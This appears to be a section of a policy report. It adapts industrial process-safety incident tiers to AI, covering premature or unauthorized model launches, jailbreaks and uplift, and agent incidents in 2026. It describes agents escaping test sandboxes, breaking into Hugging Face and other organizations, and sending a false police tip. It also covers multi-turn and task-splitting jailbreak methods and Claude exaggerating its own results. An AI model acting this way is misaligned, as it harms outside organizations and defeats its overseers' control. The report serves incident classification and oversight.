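- A developer launches a model before it has finished the tests or safeguards that its rules require.
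- An employee or business partner launches a model without the authority to do so.
- The developer's own staff or systems use a model without the controls that apply to internal use.
- Outsiders gain use of a model that the developer had opened only to a chosen group.

Outsiders who use a restricted model have got past a barrier. In the other three events someone has broken a rule, which does not by itself mean that anything dangerous got out.

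### Skipped checks

Before restarting a unit, plant staff are supposed to confirm that its equipment and procedures are ready. If they skip the check and nothing leaks, the lapse is a safety management failure, which belongs in Tier 4. If something does leak, the leak is the event to classify and the skipped check is one of its causes. The industry takes these checks seriously, since the Texas City explosion happened during a restart, but skipping one is not by itself a Tier 1 event because Tier 1 counts only material that escapes.

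This reasoning fits a model that stays in-house but fits a public launch poorly, because the launch itself puts the model in customers' hands. A launch outside its written terms is more like an emission that breaks a permit, which is Tier 1 only if it also reaches the threshold quantity and has a further effect. By analogy, a launch would be Tier 1 only if it broke a rule, the model was above a capability threshold, and people whom the missing safeguard should have stopped used the model.

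### Launching too early

Rushing a required test is different from skipping it. OpenAI knew that it would have little time to test GPT-4o before its launch in 2024. A company representative, cited by Sun Journal, said that executives had agreed to launch an earlier version that the team had already tested if the new tests found anything alarming. By the company's own account, nobody skipped a required step.

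The rules can also permit a launch that looks premature from outside. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for models that could cause severe harm, requires safeguards before deployment for any model that reaches "High" capability. In February 2026 the company launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that paying ChatGPT users got the model at once, while OpenAI withheld full API access and limited the riskiest security work to vetted professionals.

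OpenAI knew that these safeguards had weaknesses. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a launch, describes testers who spent 1,375 hours attacking a filter that OpenAI had fitted to earlier models. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, techniques that each drew forbidden answers to all six sample requests. The UK's AISI developed another in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that the jailbreaks should not block the launch because it had other safeguards behind the filter, and it planned fixes.

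This deployment would pass a purely procedural test even though customers got a model with known weaknesses, while a company that launched a harmless model one day before finishing its paperwork would fail.

### A launch without authority

The best-documented candidate is Microsoft's test of an early GPT-4 in India. In April 2026 *The New Yorker* reported that Microsoft had quietly tested the model on Bing users there in 2022. According to Madhyamam's summary of the investigation, *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft bypassed a joint board that it and OpenAI had set up to review AI systems before release, and ran the test against OpenAI's advice. *The New Yorker*'s journalists, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

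Microsoft wrote in 2023 that the companies had established the board's processes in 2021, that certain capability thresholds triggered a review before a model's first release, and that GPT-4 had gone through such a review. Both accounts can be true if the board reviewed GPT-4 after the Indian test and before the public launch in March 2023.

The evidence that a test took place is stronger than the evidence for the claim about the board. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reported in early 2023 that Microsoft had tested the chatbot publicly in November 2022 and that users had already complained about it. Semafor noted that Microsoft did not disclose the test at first.

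If *The New Yorker* is right, the Indian test was a release, because members of the public used a model that the responsible board had not cleared. But the danger was limited. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had so far shown even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. That would put the test in a lower tier, for much the same reason as the LLaMA leak. Under the industrial rule, Microsoft would record the test because it ran the service.

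Authorization alone is a poor guide to how dangerous a deployment is. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Leaders could therefore launch a dangerous model against the group's advice and still be acting within their authority, while an engineer who put a harmless model online without asking would be exceeding theirs.

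### Internal use without the required controls

The GPT-5.3-Codex launch also led to a dispute about internal use. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its own framework and therefore SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI denied the allegation (Nolan 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

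OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model with High cyber capability. These are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or works against its instructions. OpenAI called this wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that its tests and experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

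The framework's text partly supports each side. The list of required safeguards has no condition about autonomy, which supports the Midas Project's position. But the words "in conjunction with" appear in the neighboring column, where OpenAI explains the risk that the safeguards address.

OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it reviewed internal use only after the fact, and that this monitoring would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report that such risks call for. It also acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. According to the same document, the US government's CAISI saw the model produce new findings after tens of hours of analysis, which is at least some evidence of autonomy. So if the framework did require the safeguards, then by its own description OpenAI lacked an important part of them. California's attorney general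 would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

The Midas Project complained of a missing control and did not allege that anything had got out. Even if the complaint was right, such a lapse would stay in the lower tiers under the industrial reasoning. If an agent later escapes from the same deployment, the escape is the event to count, and the missing control helps explain it.

A refinery that skips a startup check still has its gas detectors, but an AI developer may skip the monitoring itself. It would then have no way of noticing a release, and its record would show none. The presumption suggested earlier for missing server logs could apply here too. If a model above a capability threshold runs without required monitoring, and the remaining records cannot show what it did, the developer would list a suspected event. After-the-fact monitoring like OpenAI's could avoid that entry if it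 covered all of the model's use.

By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with their own safeguards. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's public risk reports cover an internal model only when the company decides that the model poses significant risks beyond those of its public models. At a minimum, that includes any model doing large-scale, fully autonomous research. The two companies could therefore use equally dangerous models in the same way and break different rules, or only one of them might break a rule.

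### Outsiders with a restricted model

The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 comes closest to a release in the industrial sense. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, Anthropic had given the model to a small group that included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, amid concern that hackers would exploit it. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating, and the account of what the unauthorized users did comes from the press.

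Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reported that the group had asked the model only for simple tasks, such as building websites, to keep Anthropic from noticing. If so, the harmless use doesn't show that the lapse was minor, because the group had access to a restricted model and could have asked it for something harmful.

This is still less serious than losing the weights of the same model, because the developer can close the route. The definition should also exclude everyday account theft, since someone who logs in to a public chatbot with a stolen password gains no ability that a subscription would not provide. The event should count only if the developer had restricted the model because of its dangers rather than, for example, to test demand before a wider launch.

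Governments can also change who is authorized. In June 2026 a US export order shut down some versions of Mythos. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept their preview access, while ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lost its access. Losing access did not mean that ENISA had become a more dangerous user. A tester who kept using a model after such an order might be breaking the law, but that would not mean that the developer's safeguards had failed.

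### Rules that the developer can rewrite

All of these cases except the unauthorized use of Mythos depend on a rule that the developer wrote or agreed on with a partner. A Tier 1 trigger tied to such a rule would change whenever the rule changed.

A developer can change its own deployment standard considerably, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version, from 2023, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

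Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful company paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also promises public risk reports every three to six months. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Many outsiders who follow the company closely nevertheless believe it broke its commitments, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

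If Tier 1 included any launch without the safeguards that the developer's own policy requires, a policy change could alter whether the same launch counts. For example, suppose Anthropic launched a model able to replace a top research team while its security was too weak to protect the model. On February 23, under Anthropic's old policy, this could have been a Tier 1 event. Two days later it might not have been, even with the same model, customers and danger, because the new policy presents the matching level of security as a recommendation to the industry. This definition would still work where Anthropic kept a firm promise, as it did for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons.

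Smaller revisions would also lower a count based on the developer's policy without any improvement in safety. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month interval ran out, and its new policy lengthened the interval to six months. In May 2025, the month it launched Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, it narrowed that standard's security requirements so that they no longer covered sophisticated insiders. These changes may have been sensible, since rushed tests can be worse, and Anthropic publishes each version of its policy with its date.

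OpenAI's framework allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must announce the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework by August 2026.

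A developer also decides when its rule starts to apply. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for a halt to development of a model with "Critical" cyber capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In July 2026, several experts argued that the models behind the Hugging Face breach had reached that level (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did not directly say whether they had, and promised a technical report. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, thought the threshold had been met but acknowledged that its vague wording left room for dispute. OpenAI first designated a model as Critical on September 1, in *Path to Astra*.

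SB 53 makes published frameworks enforceable but lets companies change them. Anthropic also covers SB 53 compliance in a separate document, so a standard that referred to "the developer's policy" would have to specify which document.

Developers could file their launch terms with an outside body before testing a model, with any later changes applying only to later models. This would stop a developer from rewriting its terms to suit an imminent launch, but not from setting weak terms at the start. To prevent that, the industry would need a minimum set of tests and controls that applied to every developer, as the threshold quantities apply to every refinery.

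### What each position would require

People who disagree about what Tier 1 is for would set different conditions for a deployment event.

| Position | Conditions for Tier 1 |
|---|---|
| Count only harm | Someone dies or suffers injury because of the deployment |
| Count releases | People use a model above a capability threshold that its developer had not cleared for them; a broken rule is not enough |
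| Count untested launches too | As for releases, or outsiders get a model before the required tests have shown that it is below the threshold |
| Count missing controls too | A model above the threshold runs without a required control, even internally and even if nothing gets out; an outside body held the rule beforehand |

If untested launches count as Tier 1 events, the definition must also cover cases where later tests show that the model was harmless. Keeping such an event in Tier 1 would punish a procedural mistake as heavily as a dangerous release. Moving it down a tier would encourage the developer to finish the tests, but also to make them easy to pass. The developer would therefore have to use the tests and pass marks it had set before the launch, and let an outsider check the results.

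## How could dangerous help given to users be recognized and graded?

Dangerous help can reach an ordinary customer with a valid account, so it may not leave the unauthorized login that outsiders leave when they get into a restricted model. The help is text or code that the developer's own system sent on request. The developer has a record of the conversation, but any harm happens later and somewhere else, and the user has no reason to report it.

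The conversation may not show whether the help was dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of the security work that the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 should block. Much of it, such as breaking into a network to test its defenses, is also routine for security professionals. Anthropic wrote that context separates harmful use from legitimate use, meaning who is doing the work and under what authority, but a filter usually has little evidence of either.

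The danger also depends on uplift, which is how much more the user can do with the model than without it. An answer that anyone could copy from a textbook provides none, even if it looks alarming in a log. To measure uplift exactly, a developer would have to know what that particular user could have done without the model.

A Tier 1 definition could use any of three triggers, listed here from the least severe to the most.

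| Trigger | What someone has to establish | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass: a user gets past a safeguard | That the safeguards should have stopped the answer | The developer's logs |
| Uplift: the model gives help beyond what is otherwise available | What the user could have done without the model | Experiments, rival models, published material |
| Use: someone applies the help in an attack | That the attacker used the model, and for what | Victims, police, intelligence agencies, sometimes the developer's logs |

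An attack does not prove uplift, because the attacker may have used help that a free tool would have given just as well.

### Bypassed safeguards

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it past its safeguards, and no developer prevents all of them. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, a single attack with a request about chemical weapons had a 1.4% chance of succeeding against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Google's Gemini 4 Neon, two models from November 2026. Gray Swan takes its attacks from public competitions, so ordinary users would probably succeed less often. Even at much lower rates, a popular service would have too many bypasses to list.

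Some bypasses are much worse than others. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports that the group ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four leading models. It found 448 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 249 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. However, AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* mentions a jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

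A count of blocked requests leaves out those that bypassed the developer's filters. Finding them requires a second check, such as a later review of stored conversations. Even this review can fail if the reviewer reads messages one at a time. Kumari's *Explained* describes a technique, identified by Microsoft, that uses a series of harmless-looking questions to lead a model toward restricted content. Microsoft said it could work in fewer than ten exchanges.

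Where a developer sets its filter's boundary also affects how many bypasses it records. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests it considers harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It calls this extra zone a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. If every harmless request that got through this zone counted as a bypass, a developer that widened its margin would record more bypasses and look less safe. The count would have to depend on what the developer meant to withhold, not on everything its filter was set to block.

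Many people who look for jailbreaks are researchers who want the developer to fix them, and AI Frontiers argues that developers must give these researchers effective ways to report what they find. A jailbreak that such a researcher finds exposes a weak barrier but doesn't give dangerous help to anyone the barrier was meant to stop. It is like an inspector finding that a pipe wall is too thin, which the chemical industry puts in Tier 3.

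### Help that was not available elsewhere

Researchers usually measure uplift by giving a model to one group and withholding it from another. The main evidence from a working laboratory comes from Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of the time. Participants attempted standard laboratory tasks related to work with viruses, and the main measure was the share who completed the core sequence.

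In the group with AI, four of 77 people (5.2%) completed it, compared with five of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. One more success in the AI group would have made the groups almost equal, so the main result is compatible with a modest benefit, a modest disadvantage or no effect.

A later analysis of the same trial pooled the separate tasks, which more people had completed. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could be anything from lowering the chance of success to more than doubling it. The trial gives no good evidence that mid-2025 models let novices do dangerous laboratory work, but it is too small to rule out an effect large enough to matter for safety.

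A second trial had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices worked on biology problems at a computer, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The contrast suggests that the models helped much more with written problems than with work done by hand, although the two trials also differed in their participants and models.

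No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models had appeared by October 2026. Even a new trial would not settle how to classify a particular event, because trials take months and measure the average effect of certain models on a group of volunteers. The developer has only days to classify an event that involves one user, often a stranger.

Graders also need to check whether the answer works, because a confident but useless answer gives little help. Under a scale that Anthropic proposed for jailbreaks, a bypass scores lower if it produces many answers of which only some work, because the attacker then needs the expertise to choose between them. Checking answers takes specialist knowledge, which few people have for biological weapons, and the developer can't safely share the text widely to find more of them.

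A workable trigger would therefore have to settle the question of uplift before the event. Capability thresholds partly do this already. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member company has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. If a user gets past the safeguards on a model above a capability threshold and receives working help of the kind the safeguards were meant to block, the developer could record the event without investigating how much the user already knew.

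This would count some answers that made no difference, such as help to an expert who did not need it. The chemical industry accepts the same imprecision when it counts a large gas leak where nobody was present.

### Help that somebody used

A developer rarely learns whether a user acted on its model's advice. The police might find a conversation on a suspect's computer, but they might not look for one, and the suspect might have used several models or deleted the record. The developer is more likely to find out when the model carries out part of an attack itself, because the commands pass through the developer's service.

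In November 2025, Anthropic said that a group it believed the Chinese state sponsored had used its programming agent, Claude Code, to target about thirty organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. It got past Claude's safeguards by presenting the work as legitimate security testing and dividing it into small tasks. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, and over the next ten days it investigated, closed accounts and notified the affected organizations.

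Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90% of the work, while people intervened at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Ars Technica reported that month that several outside security researchers doubted this and questioned why attackers would get so much more out of these models than everyone else did. Anthropic also did not publish the technical traces, such as attackers' network addresses, that defenders normally share so that others can check a claim. Its own report gave further reasons for caution. Claude had often exaggerated its results, sometimes claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, and the attackers had relied mostly on existing open-source tools.

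These doubts mainly affect the estimate of uplift. If AI did 80 to 90% of the work, and the attackers' own time was the only limit, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations. If Claude mostly ran tools that skilled attackers already automate, the gain was much smaller. In either case, if Anthropic's basic account is right, somebody got past the safeguards and used the help to break into real organizations.

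A definition could waive proof of uplift once somebody has used the help in a successful attack. The chemical industry does much the same with steam, since a release that injures somebody counts whatever its quantity. But the steam must first have escaped from containment, and by the same logic a safeguard must first have failed. If a burglar asks a chatbot for directions to a street, the chatbot has helped with a crime, but no safeguard has failed.

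Kumari reports that Microsoft similarly says people should judge an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorized access, and not by the jailbreak technique alone. That is sensible for a company whose own systems are at risk, because it can examine them. It works less well as a model developer's only trigger for recording an incident, because the developer would have nothing to record until a victim came forward.

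### The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale

In November 2026 the Forum published version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, intended to let companies rate bypasses of cybersecurity safeguards in the same way. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

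A rater scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four criteria. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood.

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on what existing models or tools already offer | Attacks comparable to those of a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories of attack |
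| Ease of deployment | A highly knowledgeable person has to steer the model | A novice gets an automated result with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look the technique up |

The severity and likelihood scores add up to a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain also limits how high or low that rating can be. A jailbreak that offers nothing new cannot get a high rating even if it is easy to use, and one that offers a great deal cannot get the lowest rating even if it is hard to find. A flaw that scores zero still needs attention, but the developer's ordinary policies and security ratings can deal with it.

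A harmless invented case makes the method easier to follow, although the Forum wrote its scale only for cybersecurity. Suppose a games website has an AI assistant that explains rules but must refuse to suggest moves during rated matches. One user finds a phrase that makes it play chess for them. Another finds a way to make it play a board game the website invented, for which no other strong program exists.

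| Score | Chess trick | New-game trick |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: free chess programs play better | 3: it plays as well as it would with no rule against helping |
| Capability scope | 3: the phrase also makes it solve timed crosswords | 0: it works from one opening position only |
| Ease of deployment | 3: a beginner pastes the phrase once and the assistant plays the whole match | 0: an expert has to guide every move |
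| Ease of discovery | 3: somebody posted it on a public forum | 0: it took weeks of expensive attempts |
| Plain total | 9 | 3 |

The new-game trick ranks above the chess trick, even though the chess trick's plain total is three times as high. The chess trick has a capability gain of zero, which holds it at the bottom of the scale whatever its other scores are. The new-game trick has the highest possible gain, which keeps it off the bottom. The website's managers might still spend more time on the chess trick, because hundreds of beginners are using it to cheat. They would use the scale to see which trick gives players something they could not get before.

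Anthropic's draft, from July 2026, has almost the same four headings. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but could not confirm that one led to the other. Anthropic scores capability gain up to 4. A score of zero ends the rating; otherwise, the scores are added up to give one of five levels. Reviewers may then raise the level, for example if the flaw will take a long time to fix, but may not lower it. That rule would suit a Tier 1 standard because companies would be rating their own failures.

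Neither scale could serve as a Tier 1 test without changes, because both rate weaknesses and Tier 1 counts releases. The Forum's ease of discovery rating forecasts whether attackers will find a technique, so it is out of date once an attacker has used it. A jailbreak rated medium that criminals used for a month may be a worse event than one rated critical that a single researcher reported in confidence. The severity half of the scale transfers better, because capability gain and scope still describe what the user received.

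The capability gain scale also uses two different baselines. A score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with other tools, and a score of 3 on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A complete bypass of a weak model could therefore fit both scores if free tools were just as good. The ceiling rule suggests the score should be 0, but raters would need to know that. A 3 would also represent more danger for a strong model than for a moderately strong one, so comparing developers would require a measure of how capable their models are.

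The framework also leaves out help that a user gets without a jailbreak. If a model answers a dangerous question because its developer never expected it, there is no bypass to rate. The framework excludes help with chemical or biological weapons too, although researchers have studied uplift most carefully in those fields.

### The moving baseline

Capability gain depends on what is available elsewhere, so the same help can score high at first and zero later. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. Finding it through a jailbreak today would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it.

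This makes sense for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It also bears on a dispute from June 2026, when the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 after Amazon found a bypass, making the model unavailable for three weeks. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reported that weaker models, including the open model Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes with the same approach. The government had in effect responded to the bypass itself, while Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor because it gave no uplift. Techzine agreed with Anthropic but acknowledged that it knew little about the specifics. Anthropic published its proposed scale when the model returned, and had an obvious interest in a scale that would rate such a bypass low.

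The moving baseline is less suitable for a yearly count. Suppose a model gives the same kind of restricted help to ten users in each of two years, and between those years someone releases an open model that can also provide it. The developer's count falls from ten to zero, which looks like progress, although its safeguards have not improved and ten more people have received the help.

If the baseline includes whatever people can extract from the least protected AI model, one developer's carelessness also lowers the scores of every other developer's bypasses. FAR.AI spent about $58 to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, but found none for Fable 5 after spending more than $14,200. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that some of the successful attacks used building blocks that a person could find online in about fifteen minutes. FAR.AI's main concern is that an attacker whom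 one model refuses can move to another. SB 53 avoids making one developer's record depend on another's failings for the information it covers, because it excludes only what people could get from a source other than an AI model.

That exclusion may go too far in the other direction, because it leaves out open models that anyone can legitimately download and run. A reasonable compromise would include those models in the baseline but exclude abilities that people can get only by breaking another company's safeguards, because a Tier 1 count is meant to show how well each developer contains its own models, and a rival's weak safeguards don't affect that. Critics could fairly object that attackers don't respect this distinction, and that an answer available from a jailbroken rival adds little danger.

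The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice of baseline an open question and suggested that common industry practices might help. The chemical industry publishes changes to its thresholds in dated editions. An AI standard could likewise include a list of the kinds of help that count, revised once a year, and developers would classify each event by the edition in force when it occurred. Earlier events would keep their classification, so a revision could not improve a company's past record.

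A list revised once a year would sometimes be out of date, because open models have recently trailed closed ones by only about four to seven months in cyber ability. For part of each year, developers would record some help that had already become common. More worryingly, they could miss a new kind of help that nobody foresaw when the list was written. The standard could reduce this second error by letting its editors add entries at any time but remove them only at the yearly revision.

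## When does an AI agent's action outside its limits count?

An AI agent can do harm itself, whereas a model's answer to a dangerous question does harm only if a person uses it. An agent's actions also leave traces on other people's computers, so outsiders can often establish what it did without estimating uplift. During 2026, several developers and one government institute reported agents that had gone beyond their limits and reached real organizations. These reports are unusually detailed, but people can still disagree about which events were serious.

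### The Hugging Face breach

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software, with some of their safeguards switched off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use with its safeguards on, and the other was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had designed the test environment to keep the agents off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached it anyway on July 8 and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. The research model did most of the hacking.

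The agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level control of parts of its systems and downloaded four private code repositories. They also put some private data in public repositories, where strangers could have copied it, though they had encrypted at least one of the files. Outside Hugging Face, they stored files in a customer's account at a company OpenAI does not name, and they took over a customer's application at the cloud provider Modal. Modal confirmed that the agents did not compromise its own platform.

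METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, where they left more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 later took part in the attack.

Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, told the police, and published a disclosure on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. On July 19, OpenAI received an alert about agents misbehaving in its own systems. It connected them to the breach the next day, nine days after they had entered Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on July 21.

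OpenAI acknowledges that some of the signals it saw could have triggered an earlier response. In late May an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the hacking test but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On July 5 staff found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software service. They shut the service down, fixed the flaw and let the tests resume on July 7. The next day the agents got out by a different route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described the signals as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

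Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, according to the article *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

### Four break-ins by Claude models

The three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, after the OpenAI breach prompted it to search its records, differed in the harm they did. In the most serious, Anthropic wrote, Claude Opus 4.7 took passwords and other credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In a later assessment, Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published the malicious software package, obtained a security company's credentials when that company's scanner installed it, and used them to enter the company's database. An internal research model scanned about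 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The later assessment also disclosed a fourth case, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found no other cases as severe.

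### A test with the internet switched on

The *Incident Report* from AISI, the UK institute, covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose, so the boundary they crossed was the intended scope of the task. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none.

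In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a project volunteer to approve the code, but the volunteer refused. The agent also sent messages and files to strangers to persuade them to run harmful code. One agent left instructions in public that agents in later runs found and used.

The actions began on July 25. On July 28 AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and the institute ended every run within an hour. It notified GitHub, the platform that hosted the project, before publishing its account. AISI wrote in the accompanying technical report that, "to the best of our knowledge, no real-world harm resulted" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

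### Government websites and a murder inquiry

Google's Gemini hacked three companies, but agents have also reached public bodies. An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and OpenAI told the government three months later. The intrusion seems to have gone unnoticed for nearly two of those months. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reported that OpenAI's agents had also interacted in unplanned ways with the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The research lab Transluce recorded a crude, failed attack on the Education Department's site by agents that may have been OpenAI's.

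On October 9 Anthropic disclosed a further batch of less severe cases. Khaama Press' *Anthropic Reports AI Misbehavior on US Government Websites* lists four kinds: exploiting flaws in outside software, submitting sensitive forms without permission, bypassing data access restrictions, and using link-shortening services to evade the limits on Anthropic's own web tools. Most arose in evaluations. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

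The form submissions that drew the most attention were the false tip to the Philadelphia police and the 20 incomplete visa applications. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 left the name and contact fields blank when it sent the tip. A spam filter stopped the tip before any detective saw it.

Press accounts disagree about when the visa applications were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and one to May 2026, citing a State Department official. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates the 19 to August 2026. If the August 2025 date is correct, those 19 applications went unnoticed for more than a year.

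### What the cases have in common

In each of these cases an agent reached a real outside party, and in most of them nobody noticed for weeks or months.

| Event | First action against an outsider | Operator noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | 3 days |
| Hugging Face breach | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| False police tip | July 18 | September 28 | 72 days |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | April, for the earliest | July 24 | About 3 months, for the earliest |
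| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | About 7 months |
| Visa applications | August 2025 or May 2026 | Late September 2026 | About 4 or 13 months |

The operators also reported little measurable harm, but they were mostly judging their own conduct. Some harm is also not included in any total, such as the time a volunteer spent dealing with a fake contributor. METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 of computing credits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. That sum would probably not count under the industrial rule on direct cost, which excludes inspections.

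Most of the agents were also being tested. This may be because tests often run without the safeguards that customers' versions have. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the setup of its commercial product. It may also be because developers checked test transcripts first. Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in September that Anthropic had not answered a question about how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers over the past year. Without such figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether ordinary internal use is safer or has only been searched less thoroughly.

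Many of the agents also had tasks they could not complete as intended. OpenAI's hacking test had 898 problems, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and these 198 made up 93% of the problems that agents discussed on the message board. Claude models turned to the internet when they could not reach their fictional targets. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had everything they needed. Developers could prevent some of these events by checking that their tests are solvable, but an event's cause should not decide whether it counts.

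### Did luck decide the harm?

On one view, every uninstructed action on an outside system belongs in the top class, because the operators did little to prevent harm and it was avoided mostly by chance.

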